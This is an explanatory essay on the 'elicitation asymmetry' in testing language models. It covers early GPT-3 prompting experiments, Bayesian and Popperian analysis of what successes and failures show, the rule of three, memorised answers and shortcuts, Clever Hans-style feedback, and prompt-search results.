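# The elicitation asymmetry: what successes and failures show about a language model's abilities

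## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

The elicitation asymmetry is a principle for interpreting tests of language models, the AI systems that write text and answer questions. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure does not rule the ability out, because a different request might have produced a correct answer. People who use and study these models have appealed to the principle since 2020, often in disputes about whether a model can reason. A critic publishes a problem that a model got wrong, and a defender replies that the critic asked in the wrong way.

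The principle took shape around GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), showed that a large enough model could often work instead from a few examples typed in along with the question. Anyone with access could now test the model on a new task in a minute or two, and could just as easily test it badly.

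### Prompts, sampling and elicitation

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model, including any instructions and examples. GPT-3 only continued its prompts. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that this is different from training a model to do what the user wants. One of its examples is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. That is a reasonable continuation, since the original request could come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. Someone who saw only this output could not tell whether GPT-3 lacked the facts about the moon landing or had continued the wrong kind of document.

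Users therefore learned to write a document that the right answer would naturally continue. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, did this in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, published in July 2020. He used OpenAI's standard prompt, which had five factual questions with their correct answers, and added his own questions at the end. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. It also answered that a foot has two eyes and that there are three "bonks" in a "quoit". Lacker concluded that nonsense questions were a good way to identify a machine, but he added that the prompt contained no examples of them and that a different prompt could drastically change GPT-3's behaviour.

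Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon supplied a different prompt. He wrote a short introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two nonsense questions as examples. With this prompt, the same model, GPT-3, answered the same question about bonks with "yo be real."

Sampling also makes the result partly a matter of chance. At each step GPT-3 computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, and the software around the model picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls the pick. At zero the software always takes the most likely candidate, and at higher settings it sometimes takes a less likely one. Arram Sabeti, another early user, repeated Cammarata's test in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* and looked up the probabilities for the bonks question. The most likely word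 was "yo", at 35.91%, followed by "A", at 17.50%, which led to the sentence "A quoit has two bonks." At temperature zero a tester would see the right response every time. If the software drew words in proportion to their probabilities, more than one run in six would start with "A", the beginning of the wrong response. Running a question only once at such a setting can therefore make the model look more or less capable than it is.

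Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, larger budgets or light further training. OpenAI used light further training to make GPT-3 more helpful. It hired people to write example answers and rank outputs, and used their work to adjust GPT-3 with less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. OpenAI suggested that this "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that so little training could not have taught it much. The company offered this as one way of thinking about the process and did not measure it. The same idea underlies the whole principle that the ability is already in the trained model and the tester has to find a way to it.

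A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, and much of the later argument is about how strict those conditions should be. In 2020, GPT-3 mostly could not recognise nonsense questions with OpenAI's standard prompt, but with Cammarata's it could at least some of the time. Someone who accepts any prompt will say that GPT-3 had the capability, while someone who cares what an ordinary user would have got will say that it did not, even if they agree about every output.

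### Sabeti's demonstration

The best-known short statement of the principle is in Sabeti's post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), written later that July. He wrote that it is hard to know what GPT-3 can do, because a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work", not that the model can't do the task. He also set out to show that small changes in a prompt could radically change the quality of the output even when the model didn't fail outright.

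Sabeti made up the title of a short story, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik. He placed one of four opening sentences above the title and byline. The first introduced an award-winning short story and the second a short story. The third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the last introduced a story from fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs post fiction. He ranked the openings in advance by how good he expected the resulting stories to be, then had GPT-3 begin the story five times with each.

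Sabeti reported that the results were what he expected. After the award-winning opening, a crowd watches a ship "like pilgrims at an altar" while old buses arrive along the coast. After the fanfiction.net opening, children dig up something with legs and run home, and their parents call in scientists, who identify cockroaches. The fanfiction.net stories also had more spelling and grammar errors. This makes sense for a model that continues text, because a mediocre story is a more likely continuation of a passage labelled as amateur work.

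The demonstration is suggestive evidence, but it is small. Sabeti was the only judge of the twenty stories, and he knew which opening had produced each one. The groups also overlap in quality, since one of the fanfiction.net openings, about a hungry hunter with a can of beans, is competent. Sabeti did print the first five stories from each prompt without choosing among them, leaving out only the 4 of 24 outputs that were not stories, such as a summary or a copyright notice. Those four are failures at a task that GPT-3 performed the other twenty times. But the experiment mainly compares better and worse writing, and does not show a model moving from inability to ability.

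His earlier nonsense test comes closer to that. With an enlarged version of Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones, by Sabeti's count in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. The new prompt also introduced errors. GPT-3 at first dismissed a question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, and the error went away when he added two sensible ones. But when he rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions, GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" to six of eight, including why Hawaii has so many rainbows and where people learn to play the piano. His totals exclude these eight questions.

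Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who is sceptical of such claims, had a related doubt about a similar prompt. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones and would reject unusual questions even if they were perfectly meaningful, so he designed an experiment to check. The Hawaii and piano questions are not especially unusual, so they do not exactly confirm his suspicion, but they do suggest that GPT-3 was relying partly on surface resemblance to the examples. The better prompt certainly produced better answers, but it is harder to say whether it revealed an ability to tell sense from nonsense.

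### Gwern Branwen's fuller version

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who began experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020, gave the fullest early statement of the argument. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited him with the most comprehensive survey of the model's capabilities. Gwern's rule was that sampling can prove that a model has some piece of knowledge but cannot prove that it lacks it. GPT-3 might fail because the prompt was poor, the prompt held too few examples or the sampling settings did not suit the task. He wanted to know whether any prompt worked, and the failure of one prompt did not settle that. He wrote that he had often examined failures people showed him and found that the tester was at fault.

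He supported the rule with a comparison to IQ testing. Before testing a child, a psychologist builds rapport and checks that the child speaks the language well, is not frightened or angry, and is willing to try. It is hard to do brilliantly on an IQ test by accident but easy to fail one on purpose, so a low score from a child who dislikes the examiner means very little. Gwern made a similar point about surveys, in which a few per cent of people will agree that lizard people rule the earth, though nobody concludes from this that they cannot think.

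The comparison with testing a child is a good one, but it supports less than it may seem to. GPT-3 had no motive to fail, and the nearest equivalent is that a wrong answer is sometimes the more likely continuation of a prompt. Psychologists also do report low scores. Once they have dealt with language, mood and motivation, they treat the result as information about the child, and they give a second low score under good conditions more weight than the first.

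Gwern's demands on critics fit this reading. He wanted them to consider problems with the prompt, check the settings, try a variety of strategies and look at where the outputs went wrong before declaring that GPT-3 could not do something. He named four usual causes of failure: too little room in the prompt, poor wording, unlucky sampling, and the way GPT-3 received text, in chunks that could be whole words, which hid the spelling. He would consider the idea that language models would never solve a problem only after excluding these causes.

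### A weak reading and a strong reading

This material contains two claims that are easy to confuse. On the weak reading, a failure does not prove that a model lacks a capability, but failures can still count as evidence that it does, perhaps strong evidence if there are many of them and the tester has been careful. On the strong reading, a failure shows only that the prompt used did not work, so no number of failures is evidence about the capability.

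Sabeti's famous sentence can be taken either way. If "proves" means conclusive proof, he was stating the weak reading, and few people would object. The word "only" pushes towards the strong reading, since it suggests that the tester has learned only about the prompt. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* he made the weaker claim that you can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something, but "you can't prove that it doesn't". He still treated failures as evidence there. He left out most mathematics questions because GPT-3 generally struggled with them. He also concluded that it was pretty bad at judging physical impossibility, with the sensible qualification "at least with this prompt", after it answered that a person could walk to Mars and that a bulldozer would fit inside a breadbox.

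Gwern also moved between the readings. His remark that the failures belonged to the testers is closer to the strong one. Yet elsewhere in the same essay he argued that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, partly because many users had tried hard and failed. His explanation was that a model that never sees letters has trouble learning which words sound alike. He also tested GPT-3 on parity, which means saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The model's probabilities stayed at almost exactly fifty-fifty however many examples he supplied, and he took this as a sign that it was learning nothing from them. Someone who held the strong reading consistently could not draw either conclusion.

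Reynolds and McDonell brought the idea into a research paper and quantified it. They tested two smaller versions of GPT-3 on French-to-English translation and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
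| The labels "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |

On the larger model, a prompt with just two labels scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten example translations. On the smaller model it did not, but it still scored far higher than OpenAI's format without examples. OpenAI's published result with 64 examples, 38.3 for the larger model, remained the highest, and Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test. They tested only one language pair because of limited time and money. Still, changing the layout produced a large gain of almost fifteen points, and they concluded that GPT-3's performance without examples had been significantly underestimated.

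Reynolds and McDonell also looked at the low-scoring outputs and found that GPT-3 often had not attempted a translation. It had instead continued with another French sentence or printed blanks as if for a student to fill in. They recommended that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, report scores both with and without such non-attempts wherever testers can identify them. This recommendation applies the weak reading, since blank lines are poor evidence that a model cannot translate and a garbled translation is somewhat better evidence. The strong reading cannot distinguish between the two.

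For researchers, the choice between the readings decides whether a low score is an uncertain measurement of the model or only a record of one prompt. Sceptics have more at stake, because the case that a model cannot reason rests largely on its failures. If no failure counts as evidence, they can fairly complain that no one could refute the claim that it can. Safety evaluators, who test whether a model could do something dangerous, need the warning that a model may fail a test only because it was poorly elicited. But if failures were no evidence at all, they could never find any model safe to release.

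## Does the asymmetry hold as logic, and does it hold as evidence?

The asymmetry holds as logic, but only for one kind of claim. "Some prompt gets the model to do X", where X is a task such as translating a sentence or recognising a nonsense question, is an existential claim, which is true if at least one such prompt exists. A tester who finds a working prompt has proved it, as long as the success was not a lucky guess, but fifty failed prompts don't refute it, because the fifty-first might work. "No prompt gets the model to do X" is a universal claim, since it covers every prompt anyone could write. One working prompt refutes it, and no finite list of failures can prove it.

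The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), worked through the same pair of claims with ravens. Nobody can refute "there are white ravens" by observation, because the statement covers all of space and time, which nobody can search. For the same reason, nobody can verify "all ravens are black". Popper called such statements "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each one in only one direction. He also pointed out that scientific laws are universal claims that we can rewrite as prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". A critic who claims that no prompt will ever get a model to reason is proposing a law of this kind, and one working prompt would refute it.

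Programmers know the principle from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence. Gwern's rule about sampling follows his wording closely. Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but there were 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, so checking them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. There are far more possible prompts. GPT-3 read text as a sequence of fragments from a list of about 51,000, so prompts just four fragments long outnumber those multiplications by hundreds to one.

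Popper was careful to add that the logic itself is symmetrical. Whether a success or a failure is decisive depends on the claim under test:

| Claim | One success | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt works | Proves it | Leaves it open |
| No prompt works | Refutes it | Leaves it open |
| Every clear prompt works | Leaves it open | Refutes it |

Gwern held that the question was whether any prompt works, and only a success can settle that. A clinic that wants a model to summarise patient records needs to know whether the model does the job every time someone asks clearly. A single failure would show that it doesn't, even after a thousand successes. "The model can do arithmetic" could mean that some prompt works or that the model is reliable, and proving the first doesn't prove the second.

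### Why a failure is still evidence

The strong reading also infers that because failures cannot prove inability, they are no evidence of it, which does not follow. No experiment has proved that perpetual motion is impossible, but centuries of failed machines are a good reason to expect the next one to fail.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, examined the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In one of his examples, bear tracks in the snow around a cabin are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has. It follows mathematically that someone who looks for tracks and finds none should think a visit less likely than before. But someone who never looked outside has learned nothing, and neither has someone whose friend at the cabin covers up any bear tracks, because the snow would then be smooth whether or not a bear had come.

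Both exceptions have counterparts in tests of language models. A tester whose prompt did not pose the task has not looked, as when GPT-3 printed blanks instead of a translation. A token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write, can have the same effect as the friend if it runs out before the model answers. These are spurious failures. Their causes are unrelated to the ability tested, so a capable model would fail in the same way as an incapable one.

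Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reached a similar verdict on arguments that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. They argued that the examples logic textbooks list as fallacies are weak rather than unsound. We need numbers to say how weak a particular argument is.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. Here, C stands for "the model is capable of X", F stands for "the model failed", and the vertical bar means "given that".

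P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose a tester starts with P(C) and P(not C) both at 0.5. Suppose also that a capable model would succeed on each attempt with probability 0.3, independently of the other attempts, and that an incapable model would always fail. A capable model then fails five times in a row with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.168. After five failures, the rule gives the probability that the model is capable as 0.168 × 0.5 ÷ (0.168 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 0.14.

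The answer changes a lot if even a capable model rarely succeeds. If its probability of success is 0.05 per attempt, it fails five times in a row 77% of the time, and the same five failures lower the estimate only to about 44%. Defenders who call a handful of failures uninformative may well have a case like this in mind. They would be nearly right, though the failures still provide a little evidence.

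Even a single failure must count as some evidence against the ability. Suppose the tester's initial estimate that the model has the ability is 50%, and a model with the ability succeeds on a given attempt with probability 0.3. The tester then expects a success with probability 0.15, half of 0.3. A success would raise the estimate to 100%, and a failure would lower it to about 41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average exactly 50%. The average always equals the initial estimate, because a tester who expected the result to move the estimate up or down on average should have moved it already. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a success must therefore lower it after a failure. On the strong reading, successes raise the estimate and failures leave it unchanged, which no consistent set of probabilities allows.

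In this example, a success still adds fifty points and a failure takes away nine, so the weak reading is correct that a success is much stronger evidence than a failure.

The starting probability also matters. After the same five failures, a defender and a sceptic should both divide their odds that the model is capable by about six. A defender who began at 90% would still be at 60%, while a sceptic who began at 10% would be at 2%. They would still disagree, and each could reasonably feel that the test had not gone against them.

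Much of the disagreement is about the 0.3, which depends on what "capable" means. If a model must succeed nine times in ten to count as capable, two failures lower the probability that it is capable from 50% to 1%. If one success in a thousand is enough, five failures barely change that probability.

Brewer raises a philosophical objection in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, criticising the view that missing evidence counts when finding it was highly expected. Scientists who study the deep past often appeal to missing evidence even though they had little hope of finding any. Brewer argues that this is justified because it helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions connected with the main hypothesis. The calculation above does not require high expectations, since even the 0.05 case moved the estimate a little. But Brewer's account does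 describe how careful testers use failures. A wrong answer gives them a reason to check the wording, the settings and the scoring, and what they find determines how much the failure should count.

### Many attempts and varied attempts

The worked example assumed that attempts are independent, but testers' attempts rarely are. Someone who gets a wrong answer usually changes a few words and tries again with the same format, examples and settings. If the format caused the first failure, it will probably cause the second. A tester could have added a hundred nonsense questions to OpenAI's standard prompt without learning that GPT-3 would reject some of them when given Cammarata's introduction.

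Suppose there is a 50% chance that a whole family of similar prompts misses the ability, so that even a capable model fails with every one of them. Otherwise, a capable model succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.3, as before. Its probability of failing five times is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.168, or 0.584. If we start with a 50% probability that the model has the ability, Bayes' rule lowers it to 0.584 ÷ 1.584, about 37%, after five failures. Further failures with similar prompts lower this estimate only slightly, because the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at 0.5. The estimate can never fall below 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 33%.

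| Failures in a row | Independent attempts, success rate 0.3 | Independent attempts, success rate 0.05 | One family of prompts, 50% chance that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 49% | 46% |
| 5 | 14% | 44% | 37% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 26% | 33% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 0.6% | 33% |

If a model can do a task but rarely succeeds, it takes more attempts to find out whether it has the ability. But if every attempt shares a flaw, such as a poor prompt template, more attempts can fail to settle the question at all. A hundred failures with one template may be little more evidence than ten.

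Varying the prompts gets past this limit. Suppose each family of prompts has an independent 50% chance of missing the ability. Twenty failures within a single family would leave the estimate at 33%. Twenty failures spread evenly over four families would lower it to about 10%, and one failure in each of twenty families would lower it to about 4%.

The families of prompts have to differ in whatever might be causing the failures. If Gwern was right that GPT-3 rhymed badly because its input didn't show individual letters, twenty rewordings of a request for a rhyme all share that flaw and belong to one family. A tester learns more by spelling words out letter by letter, adding worked examples or letting the model write out its reasoning, since each of these removes a different possible cause. Even then, all the prompts may share some other flaw. If a tester starts with a 50% estimate that the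 model has the ability, and sees a 10% chance that every prompt they have thought of has the same hidden problem, no number of failures should lower that estimate below about 9%.

Software testers have a stricter version of this method. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay in a programming newsletter, describes dividing a program's possible inputs into classes and proving that if the program gives a correct result for one member of a class, it does so for the rest. Testers then test one member of each class. People who test language models have no such proof, so they must judge which prompts belong together. They can easily get this wrong, since a change as small as Reynolds and McDonell's two labels can alter the results a great deal.

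### Making the claim refutable

Popper later raised a more basic difficulty. In a passage from *Conjectures and Refutations*, reproduced in Pelle's forum thread *Karl Popper* (2019), he considered the claim that some sequence of Latin verses will summon the Devil if recited in the right way at the right time and place. He believed the claim was false, but no observation could refute it. He also argued that it was almost certain to be true in a large enough universe, so no evidence could ever lower its probability. If the same were true of prompts, the Bayesian case against the strong reading would fail.

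Something similar does hold for a completely unrestricted claim about prompts. Some possible prompts contain the answer and ask the model to copy it, so "Some text gets the model to print the right answer" is almost certainly true, however often ordinary prompts fail. But this is uninteresting, since a model that can only copy would also pass. People who argue about capabilities usually mean a narrower set of prompts, such as those a person could write without already knowing the answer. In the worked example, the assumption that an incapable model would always fail relied on such a restriction.

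An existential claim becomes testable when it is detailed enough. Popper gave the example of hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The periodic table implied that it existed, but every search failed until Niels Bohr worked out several of its properties from his theory of the atom.

Claims about language models need different details, mainly about the test conditions. A defender might say that, with a calculator and a limit of 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model will solve at least 30% of a given set of problems using at least one of twenty specified prompts. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) A tester can run all twenty prompts, and if none comes close to 30%, the claim is false. A success with a twenty-first prompt, or with ten times as many tokens, would support a different claim but wouldn't make this one true. *Testing can show the presence of bugs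 but not the absence* makes the same argument about ordinary software. Nobody can test a program on every possible date, but someone can test it on every date within 10,000 years of today, which covers the dates most people care about.

In such a bargain, the defender can no longer appeal to prompts nobody has written yet, and the critic can no longer conclude from a low score alone that the model could never do the task. They also have to agree on the conditions, and no standard method exists for choosing them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) lists the lack of a rigorous conception of capabilities as an open problem.

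A critic who wants to make a broader negative claim needs more than failures. Dijkstra thought that testing a program as a black box could never establish its correctness, and he wanted programmers to reason from its internal structure instead. Gwern's argument that the model couldn't rhyme was partly of this kind, because his explanation, if correct, also applies to prompts nobody has tried.

### The rule of three

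Even a bounded claim leaves some uncertainty, because a model can fail by chance. If a tester runs one prompt a hundred times and never sees a success, the true success rate could still be somewhat above zero. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no successes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3/n. A hundred failures give an upper limit of about 3%, and three hundred give about 1%.

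The 3 comes from finding the highest true rate p at which a run of n failures would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the probability of that run, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is poor for short runs. After five failures, the exact limit is 45%, but the rule gives 60%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for n above 30. The paper reminds surgeons who report a series of operations without a death or complication that the risk is not zero.

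The rule assumes independent trials with a constant success rate. A hundred runs of one prompt at temperature zero amount to roughly one trial, because the output hardly varies. Runs at a higher temperature count separately, but the limit applies only to that prompt at those settings. If the tester draws a hundred prompts at random from a large collection, the limit applies to the average success rate across the collection. The collection could still contain one excellent prompt, and a skilled person might find it quickly because they would not search at random.

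The tester must also be able to recognise a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that anyone reading a report of zero adverse events ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. For a language model, this means checking that the scoring software accepts correct answers in unexpected formats and that the token budget left enough room for the model to give a correct answer.

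The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye for X-ray imaging that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the risk of the old one. When Winkler and colleagues started instead from the assumption that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one, their 95% limit was 0.11%. Several standard starting assumptions that statisticians use to represent ignorance gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%. When the data contain no cases of the event, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption, as it did for the defender and the sceptic.

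Small tests make the problem worse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can overestimate how often unobserved side effects occur. Similarly, if a model that can never do a task fails it ten times, the upper limit on its success rate is still 26%. A safety evaluator may sensibly plan for that limit in case the model is dangerous, but a business would be foolish to rely on the model to succeed a quarter of the time.

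A low limit on the success rate can also be less reassuring than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next hundred attempts. That may be enough for someone who can recognise a correct answer and keep asking, though it is useless to someone who asks once and needs a correct answer.

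## What does a success show, and when has the prompt supplied the answer?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that a model without the ability would always fail, so a single success was conclusive. Few real tests meet that assumption. A model without the ability may still answer correctly by luck, because the answer was in its training data, or because a shortcut happens to work on the test questions. Sometimes the person writing the prompts has done the hard part of the task. A success shows that the model has the ability only if the tester has accounted for these possibilities.

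### Lucky guesses

Suppose a capable model answers a certain kind of yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and an incapable model guesses and is right 50% of the time. A tester who starts from even odds and sees one right answer should raise the probability that the model is capable to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. One wrong answer should lower it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. Here the failure is the stronger evidence, and it takes three right answers to outweigh one wrong one. This is the reverse of what Gwern and Sabeti described.

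The balance changes as the question gets harder to guess:

| Type of question | Chance of guessing right | Probability of capability after one success | Probability of capability after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Four options | 25% | 78% | 12% |
| Ten options | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Open answer | one in a million | almost 100% | 9% |

A success and a failure are equally informative when there are ten options, and a success is stronger evidence only when there are more. The elicitation asymmetry therefore depends on the task. Nobody writes a working program or translates a page of French by luck, so a defender has a much better case when pointing to one of these than to a correct "yes".

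Asking more questions soon makes luck an unlikely explanation. Ten right answers in a row on yes/no questions would raise the tester's estimate from 50% to 99.7%. GPT-3 wasn't guessing in Sabeti's nonsense test, where it handled 43 of 51 questions correctly. Someone tossing a coin would do that well less than once in a million attempts.

Trying more prompts makes a lucky success more likely. If a tester puts the same yes/no question to a guessing model with five different prompts, and each prompt amounts to a fresh guess, there is a 97% chance that at least one will produce the right answer. A capable model would almost always succeed too, so learning that one of five prompts worked should raise the estimated chance that the model has the ability from 50% to only about 51%. The same problem affects longer tests. A guessing model has a 2% chance of scoring at least 15 out of 20 with any one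 prompt, but if the tester tries twenty prompts and reports the best score, the chance is about 34%. If that score was luck, running the winning prompt on twenty new questions would usually reveal it.

### Memorised answers and shortcuts

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the best-known sceptics about reasoning in language models, compares the problem of memorised answers to a job interview in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). The first candidate who had to explain why manhole covers are round may have revealed something about their analytical skills. Today the question mostly reveals whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has read far more of those lists than any candidate.

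His group had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on Blocks World, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. To find out whether it was planning or recalling similar plans, the researchers changed the names of the objects and actions but kept the structure of the problems the same. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software had no trouble. This is good evidence that GPT-4's successes depended on familiar words. It is weaker evidence that they were pure recall, because unfamiliar names might also make a problem harder for a system that was planning, as they probably would for a person.

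A shortcut is a method that gives right answers on a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate it with Kevin, who seems good at telling Ming vases from forgeries. He may instead be separating undamaged vases from damaged ones, which in this collection happen to be the fakes. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Other researchers showed that three crude rules could explain much of its score. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote questions on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped.

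The problem persists in newer models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who found that reasoning models used surface-level shortcuts to do well on visual puzzles designed to test analogy. This matters to Mitchell because people want a system to be right for the right reasons so that they can trust it on the next problem, particularly when nobody can easily check the answer.

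Memorisation and shortcuts can be good enough for some purposes. Harding and Sharadin point out that an auctioneer could employ a Kevin who had memorised every vase that would ever come up for sale. He could spot forgeries there, and the auctioneer would have a problem only if a vase he hadn't memorised arrived.

### Ernest Davis's test of the "yo be real" prompt

Luck can't explain GPT-3's score on the nonsense questions, but a shortcut might. In June 2022 "rictic", a user of the forum LessWrong, said that GPT-3 could often distinguish meaningful questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer "yo be real" to the nonsense. Davis tested this claim because GPT-3 might only have been picking out unusual questions, as described in the first section.

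Davis first saw a problem with the prompt, because people also say things like "be real" when a question is meaningful but nobody could be expected to know the answer. He therefore asked for three kinds of response: the correct answer if GPT-3 could give it, "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but GPT-3 couldn't answer it, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He added an example of each. For nonsense, he used the question of how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud.

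GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, as Davis had predicted. One asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and another whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis tried some of his questions with rictic's exact prompt, and GPT-3 still rejected the same ones, so his changes to the prompt had not caused the error. With his own prompt, GPT-3 also answered "I don't know" to many easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

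GPT-3 got five of the seven questions right where it committed to an answer. Each of the seven offered a choice between two answers, so guessing at random would do at least as well 23% of the time. One of the right answers was that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024. GPT-3 also said yes when Davis asked about 7 April, so its first answer is not good evidence that it knew astronomy.

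Davis's rival explanation doesn't fit everything either. GPT-3 answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, a question at least as odd as the one about the hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster, and both answers were right. Davis concluded that GPT-3 was doing better than chance at separating the three categories but was not reliable. He published all of the roughly two dozen questions he had run with the new prompt, and he called the sample very small. The test is enough to show that "GPT-3 can tell sense from nonsense" was too generous a description of the earlier successes, but not to establish what GPT-3 was doing instead.

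### Clever Hans

Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous in the early 1900s for doing arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small movements his questioners made without realising it, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Kambhampati thinks people often help language models in the same way. Someone who knows the solution asks for a plan, sees that it is wrong, asks the model to try again, and stops when the plan is right. The model has only guessed, and the person has chosen among the guesses, perhaps without meaning to, so he credits the person with the result. He would ask whether a person or a program sent the follow-up prompts, who certified the final answer, and whether the follow-ups added knowledge about the problem or merely urged the model to try again. He prefers that a separate program check each plan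 and send the corrections.

How much of a success such feedback can explain depends on the number of possible answers. If the question is yes or no, "wrong, try again" reveals the answer, and with ten options nine such replies are always enough. Suppose the answer is a plan of twenty moves, with four options for each move and only one plan that works. There are about 1.1 trillion possible plans, so a thousand random guesses would almost certainly miss the right one, even with a person rejecting each wrong guess. If a model finds the plan within a thousand tries, the model has contributed most of what was needed to find it.

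More specific feedback can lead even a random guesser to the correct plan. If the person points to the first wrong move each time, and the guesser keeps the moves before it and tries an option not yet ruled out, the guesser will need at most sixty corrections, because each of the twenty moves has only three wrong options. Two transcripts could both end in a correct plan after fifty follow-ups, and only the wording of the follow-ups would show whether the model or the person had found it. Pfungst's method also works here, because a person who doesn't know the answer and can't check it can't steer the model towards it.

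### When "some prompt works" is trivial

A prompt can also contain the answer. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a model is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. The output is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can do arithmetic.

Less obvious prompts can have much the same effect. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treated the prompt as a control signal and measured how far it could push a model's output. They took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target next token for each. An algorithm then searched for a string of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They tested three open models, the largest with about 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

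| Target for the next token | Share of targets reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the text | over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | at least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, from most to least likely | 46% (one model, Falcon-7b) |

In the first two rows, nearly every right continuation had a ten-token prompt that produced it, but so did most of the 75 most likely continuations, nearly all of which were wrong. So the existence of such a prompt is hardly any evidence that the model had learned the right answer. Prompts of four tokens or fewer even made some of the tokens a model had rated least likely the most likely.

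This is less surprising given how much information a short prompt can hold. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so choosing one token is equivalent to making 16 yes/no decisions, and choosing ten is equivalent to making 160. A search algorithm that is given the target therefore has ample capacity to encode it in a string that looks like gibberish.

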